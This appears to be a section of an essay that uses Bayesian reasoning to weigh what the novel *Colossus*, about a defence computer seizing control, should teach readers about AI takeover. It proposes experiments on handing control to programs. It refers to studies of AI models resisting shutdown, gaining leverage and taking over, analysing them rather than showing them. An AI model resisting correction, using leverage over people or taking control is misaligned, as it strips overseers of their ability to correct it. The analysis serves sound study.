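Some scientists use science fiction as a source of ideas to test. In *The science fiction science method* (*Nature*, 2025), Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon propose simulating a technology that doesn't exist yet, putting people into controlled versions of it, and measuring what they do. They had already done this with driverless cars. Their Moral Machine website showed people unavoidable crashes, asked whom the car should spare, and collected more than 40 million decisions before anyone could buy such a car. In other experiments, volunteers took orders from a robot boss secretly controlled by a person, and many obeyed even when they felt uncomfortable.

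*How Science Fiction Can Save Us*, a Nautilus article that the same three scientists wrote for general readers, shows how to turn a plot into an experiment. In a story by Ted Chiang, people raise digital pets, then learn that the company behind them is bankrupt and its virtual world will close. In the experiment, a volunteer would spend an hour teaching an AI companion and earn $20. The experimenters would then tell her they are about to delete it. She could let them, give up half her money to save it, or sell it to another company for $5. They could vary the price, or have the companion say it is afraid, and see how volunteers' choices change. Unlike a survey, the experiment would show what people do rather than what they think they would do.

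Experiments could also test the human half of *Colossus*. Volunteers could run a simulated defence system alongside a program that does the job better than they do, with real money depending on the result. The experimenters would offer to let the program take over completely, but only half the volunteers would be able to take control back later. Comparing how often each group accepts would show how much irrevocability puts people off, which matters for the forecast claim. A second experiment could measure how quickly volunteers give way when the program withholds its help until they restore a connection.

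Rahwan and colleagues acknowledge that such studies can go wrong in several ways. People may not behave as they would in the real future, and students playing for $20 may not decide as presidents would. The real technology may differ from the simulated one. Society may also change before the technology arrives, as when the Covid pandemic made people more willing to accept care robots. The researchers recommend studying technologies that exist at least as small prototypes and effects that appear quickly. They think AI's "most ambitious, civilization-changing scenarios" are hard to study in this way, and advise breaking AI into narrower applications. By that advice, an experiment could reasonably study the hand-over but not the takeover.

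They also warn that volunteers may fill gaps in a description with science fiction they already know. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude did much the same in the invented office. Experimenters can give human volunteers more detail, but the surest remedy for a language model is to keep the stories out of its training, as Tice and colleagues tried to do. Training each of their small models took about 20,000 hours of computing on a specialised AI chip.

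## Putting a number on what the novel adds

Researchers can count how often an AI model resists a shutdown, or how many volunteers hand over a simulated defence system. A reader of *Colossus* has no such data, but she can still say how much the book changed her credences and check whether the change is reasonable. She might raise a credence merely because someone wrote the book, because it led her to an argument, or because it gave her an idea that had never occurred to her. Each reason needs a different calculation. The credences in these calculations are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

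### Bayes' rule

The usual tool takes its name from Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century English clergyman, and is simplest in terms of odds. A credence of 20% is the same as odds of 20:80, or 1:4. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

In the wet pavement example, suppose someone starts with a credence of 20% that it rained overnight. She thinks the pavement is certain to be wet after rain and is also wet after one in five nights without rain. The likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5, so seeing the wet pavement raises her odds from 1:4 to 5:4 and her credence to about 56%. On the street that the cleaning truck sprays, the ratio is 1 and her credence stays at 20%.

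### The fact that someone wrote it

Consider a reader whose credence in the forecast claim is 5%, or odds of 1:19. To work out how the existence of *Colossus* should affect that credence, she needs the probability that someone would have written a novel like it if events of that kind are going to happen, and the probability that someone would have written one if such events never will.

Both probabilities are high. Writers have told stories about creations that turn on their makers at least since *Frankenstein* (1818). In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", the robots kill nearly everyone. Publishers buy these stories because people enjoy them. Suppose she sets the probabilities at 0.97 and 0.95. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.02, her odds become 1.02:19, and her credence rises from 5% to about 5.1%.

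She would have learned more if nobody had ever written such a novel. The ratio would then be 0.03 ÷ 0.05 = 0.6, and her credence would fall to about 3.1%.

She also shouldn't count each novel as independent evidence, because novelists read one another and publishers look for books like the ones that sold last year. A hundred independent novels, each with a ratio of 1.02, would multiply her odds by more than seven and raise her probability from 5% to about 28%. But once she knows that people enjoy stories about rebellious machines, the hundredth such story is almost certain to exist whatever real machines will do, so its ratio is even closer to one.

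An author's expertise raises the ratio only if the author would probably have written something different had the facts been different. Suppose an engineer who has spent years on missile-control software publishes a novel in which a particular safeguard fails. A reader might think the engineer had a 30% chance of choosing that plot if the real safeguard has the flaw, and a 10% chance otherwise. The ratio is three, which would raise a credence of 5% in the flaw to about 14%. If the engineer had also published a technical report on the flaw, the novel would give someone who had read the report no further evidence of it.

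Plumer sets a similar condition for alternative history, such as Robert Harris's *Fatherland* (1992), in which Germany won the war in Europe. He thinks these novels can help people understand what really happened, "given a knowledgeable author". Jones's naval service, if the reports are right, could raise the ratio a little for claims about frightened officers, but the ratio for claims about the machine stays close to one.

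### What the argument is worth

A reader who works through the plot may end up with the argument for the conditional claim, with its five premises about motive, detection, leverage, lack of restraint and typicality. She can give each premise a credence on the supposition that the earlier ones are true, then multiply:

| Premise | Illustrative credence, given the ones before | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
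| Motive | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Detection | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Leverage | 0.7 | 0.50 |
| No restraint | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| Typicality | 0.5 | 0.15 |

The words "given the ones before" matter because the premises are connected. For instance, a machine that wants to keep working is more likely to watch for saboteurs, so her credence in detection should be higher once she supposes the machine has that motive.

The result, about 15%, is the minimum for her credence in the conditional claim. If all five premises are true, the claim must be true, but it could also be true for reasons the argument leaves out. Suppose she thinks the claim would have a 10% chance of being true if at least one premise were false. Her credence is then 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.1, or about 24%.

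A credence of 0.5 in typicality is generous, because tests of real AI models suggest that their behavior varies with training. If she lowers that credence to 0.05, the floor falls to about 1.5%. If she asks only whether Colossus itself would fire, she doesn't need typicality, and the floor is 30%.

The argument gives much less support to the forecast claim. If she thinks there is a 2% chance that any state will ever hand over its weapons in this way, her probability for a takeover by that route would be only 2% even if she were certain of the conditional claim.

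### Learning by thinking

Suppose that before reading the book, she gave the conditional claim a credence of 5%, and would have given the same five figures for the premises if asked. After reading it, she raises her credence in the claim to 15%. Bayes' rule does not easily account for this change, because she has learned no new fact about any machine.

Bayesians usually require a person's credences to be *coherent*, meaning that nobody could sell her a set of bets that she would lose whatever happened. Logical truths hold whatever happens, so a bet against one is a sure loss, and a coherent person must be certain of all of them. She must therefore know everything that follows from anything she considers, a requirement called *logical omniscience*. Nobody meets it, so by this standard the reader was already irrational before she opened the book. The philosopher Daniel Garber, in *Old Evidence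 and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), objects that not knowing the smallest prime number above a million is no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

Garber was answering a problem Clark Glymour had raised about scientists. In 1915 Einstein argued for his new theory of gravity by showing that it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for more than half a century. But if Einstein was already certain of the oddity, its probability was one whether or not his theory was true, so the likelihood ratio was one and the oddity should not have raised his confidence in the theory. Garber replied that Einstein's confidence rose because he discovered that the theory implied the oddity.

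We could allow for such discoveries by letting people revise their credences when they notice a conflict, but Garber thinks this gives too little guidance. The reader could resolve her conflict by raising her credence in the conclusion to 15%, or by keeping it at 5% and lowering her confidence in the premises to fit.

Garber proposes thinking of Bayesian theory as a pocket calculator instead of a robot scientist. A person enters only the sentences that matter to her problem, and one of them can be "this theory implies that fact". The calculator treats this sentence as a single unit, so she can be unsure of it as she can be unsure of the weather. Garber adds the condition that anyone who is certain of a theory, and certain that it implies a fact, must also be certain of the fact. He then proves that she can remain uncertain about implications without exposing herself to a sure loss from bets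 on the sentences she has entered.

In his example, someone has a credence of 0.4 in a theory, 0.4 in the claim that the theory implies a known fact, and 0.3 in both being true. When she discovers that the implication holds, her credence in the theory rises to 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 0.75. Her odds on the theory go from 2:3 to 3:1, so the discovery has a likelihood ratio of 4.5.

The reader of *Colossus* can do the same. Before reading, she gives 15% to all five premises being true. She gives only 20% to the sentence "these premises would guarantee the conditional claim", because she has never put the premises together. If she treats the two as independent, she gives 3% to both being true, which is consistent with a credence of 5% in the conditional claim. When she works through the argument and becomes certain of the guarantee, her credence in the premises is 3% divided by 20%, or 15%, so her credence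 in the conditional claim rises to at least 15%.

Colin Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, argues that no approach like Garber's can solve the problem of old evidence, and that a traditional Bayesian solution exists. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* criticises later versions that try to cover looser kinds of explanation as well as strict implication. That criticism matters for fiction because the arguments readers draw from novels are usually loose. But whatever the correct theory is, people do learn by thinking, and the 15% floor doesn't depend on Garber being right.

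### A possibility nobody had considered

Some of Jones's first readers had probably never wondered whether a computer might take power. They had no odds on it, even low ones, for Bayes' rule to update. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, call this kind of change *awareness growth* and distinguish two forms of it. Someone guessing what a cinema will show tonight might consider only thrillers and comedies, then realise that it could be a drama. This is *expansion*, which adds an outcome that excludes the others. If she instead realises that the film's dialogue could be easy or difficult, she splits the outcomes she already had, which is *refinement*.

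The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for both kinds, called Reverse Bayesianism. Under this rule, becoming aware of new possibilities should not change the ratios between old credences. If she thought a thriller twice as likely as a comedy, she should still think so after remembering that a drama is also possible.

Steele and Stefánsson give counterexamples. In one, you see your partner enter your best friend's house after she told you she would be working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Then someone points out that they may be planning your surprise party. The new possibility makes an affair less likely compared with, say, a warm friendship, because it explains the evidence that had pointed to an affair.

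Both approaches apply to *Colossus*. Suppose a reader in 1966 asks what will happen if a state puts a computer in sole charge of its missiles, and sensibly leaves some room for outcomes she can't name. The figures are illustrative:

| Outcome | Before reading | After, with old ratios kept | After, with old ratios changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| It works as intended | 50% | 50% | 44% |
| It breaks down | 20% | 20% | 20% |
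| It launches by mistake | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| It takes control from its builders | Not considered | 4% | 10% |
| Something else | 10% | 6% | 6% |

In the third column, she takes all the points for the new outcome from "something else". In the last column, she realises that a computer planning a takeover might behave perfectly for years. Quiet service would then be weaker evidence that it works as intended, so she moves six more points from the first row. Steele and Stefánsson would allow this, but there is no rule for how many points to move.

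Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, suggests that a person first revises the set of possibilities she is considering and then, as a separate step, extends her beliefs to cover the new ones. *Colossus* helps a great deal with the first step but hardly at all with the second. The philosopher Robert Stecker, whom Plumer discusses, points out that literature contains "far too many" possibilities for all of them to be true.

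Thinking of a new outcome doesn't always mean that the probability of "something else" should fall. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of serious rivals to their theories. In Votsis's summary of the argument, the available evidence supported these rivals about equally well. Stanford calls this failure the problem of unconceived alternatives, and concludes that today's best theories probably have such rivals too. A reader who had overlooked something as simple as a computer refusing orders might conclude that her list of outcomes was poor, and keep "something else" at 10% or even raise it.

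Finnur Dellsén replies to Stanford in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals* that the danger depends on how scientists organise their work and how long they have had to look for rivals. If he is right, a reader in 1966 had good reason to leave plenty of room for surprises, because few people had studied how intelligent machines might behave. Far more people study this now, but the machines change every few months, so it would still be unwise to leave no room for surprises.

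### Checking a change of mind

A reader can also work backwards from a change in her credence to the likelihood ratio it implies. Suppose her credence in the forecast claim was 5% before she read *Colossus* and 20% after. Her odds rose from 1:19 to 1:4, so she treated the novel as evidence with a likelihood ratio of (1 ÷ 4) ÷ (1 ÷ 19) = 4.75. She should ask what justifies that ratio.

The book's existence doesn't give a ratio of 4.75. Since no probability is above one, a ratio that high would mean that if nothing like the plot was ever going to happen, the chance of anyone writing such a novel was at most 21%. That is hard to believe, given how much science fiction is written.

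She may have a better reason. If the book led her to an argument, she should be able to name a premise she now believes more strongly. If it gave her a new idea, she should be able to say what was missing from her list. Either way, she needs to explain why this makes the forecast claim more likely, and not only the conditional claim. If she can't, the book probably moved her because it absorbed her, as stories did in Green and Brock's experiments, and she should go back to about 5%.

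The check also works for reassuring books. Someone whose estimate drops from 5% to 2% after reading Banks's Culture novels has treated them as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 0.39, and that ratio needs just as much justification.

She should write down her credence before she starts reading, because people who pick up a belief from a story sometimes think they held it all along. She should repeat the check a few weeks later, since a story's influence may grow with time.

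Another warning sign is a change that she could have predicted. If she knows that some evidence will make a claim look more likely, she should already have raised her credence in the claim. Reasonable people can expect to change their minds, but not, on average, in a particular direction. In the abstract of a talk at Stockholm University, Stefánsson argues that hardly any general rules govern awareness growth itself, but that rationality strictly constrains how people can expect to respond to growth they foresee. Someone who picks up a thriller about a murderous computer knows roughly how she will feel at the end. If she can predict that she will finish it more worried, her worry isn't a response to anything she found out.

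### Objections to the numbers

Many people would say that nobody has a credence of exactly 5% in a claim as vague as the forecast claim. Garber notes that most objections to the Bayesian framework concern assumptions like this one, that a person's confidence is always a single number. One reply is to use a range. A reader who can only say that her credence lies between 1% and 20% can apply the ratio of 1.02 to both ends and get about 1.02% and 20.3%. She still doesn't know what to believe about machines, but she knows that the novel's existence makes almost no difference to the answer. A ratio of 4.75 would give her a range from about 5% to 54%, so it matters a great deal whether she is entitled to use that ratio.

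The ratio of 1.02 is also invented. Another reader might prefer 1.1, or 0.99 because some novelists avoid plots they think will come true. But someone who thinks the ratio is five has to describe a world in which machines never rebel and hardly anyone writes stories about machine rebellion. People who disagree about the ratio therefore have something definite to argue about, which they would not have if they only called the book "thought-provoking" or "just a story".

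Multiplying the premises' probabilities can lead to a different mistake. A critic can make any argument look weak by splitting it into many steps and giving each a cautious 0.8 out of habit. Ten such steps multiply to about 11%, as they did for Jones's plot, even if the critic would have given the whole argument 50% before splitting it. The reader can guard against this by also estimating the probability of the whole argument directly and, if the two figures disagree, asking which she trusts more.

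Glymour has a more basic doubt. He thinks degrees of belief are at best a by-product, and that what matters is the structure connecting evidence to a theory. Much of this is right about *Colossus*, where the list of premises is more useful to a reader than the final 15%. Garber answers that structure alone doesn't settle how *well* evidence supports a theory. With extra assumptions, someone could connect almost any evidence to almost any hypothesis, even a sociological survey to an equation in physics. Similarly, a determined reader could connect any novel to any claim about machines, so she has to ask how believable the connecting assumptions are, and a rough number is one way to answer.

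The figure for "something else" may seem the hardest to defend, because it assigns a credence to outcomes that nobody can describe. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson doubt that anyone can make sense of a category that covers everything she hasn't thought of, but they accept a more modest version for someone who suspects she has missed something relevant to her decision. People routinely make this kind of allowance. A commuter deciding whether to cycle to work may allow for "some unusual road incident" without listing collisions and swooping magpies.

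They apply this to proposals to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. A policymaker might prefer to go ahead in every situation she can name, and still reasonably refuse because of the harm she fears in situations she can't. Jones's President could have reasoned in the same way. An unemotional, impregnable machine would reduce every danger he had in mind. But if he had given even a small credence to "something else", and remembered that nobody could correct a mistake after the hand-over, he would have had a reason to keep a switch without imagining what Colossus would do.
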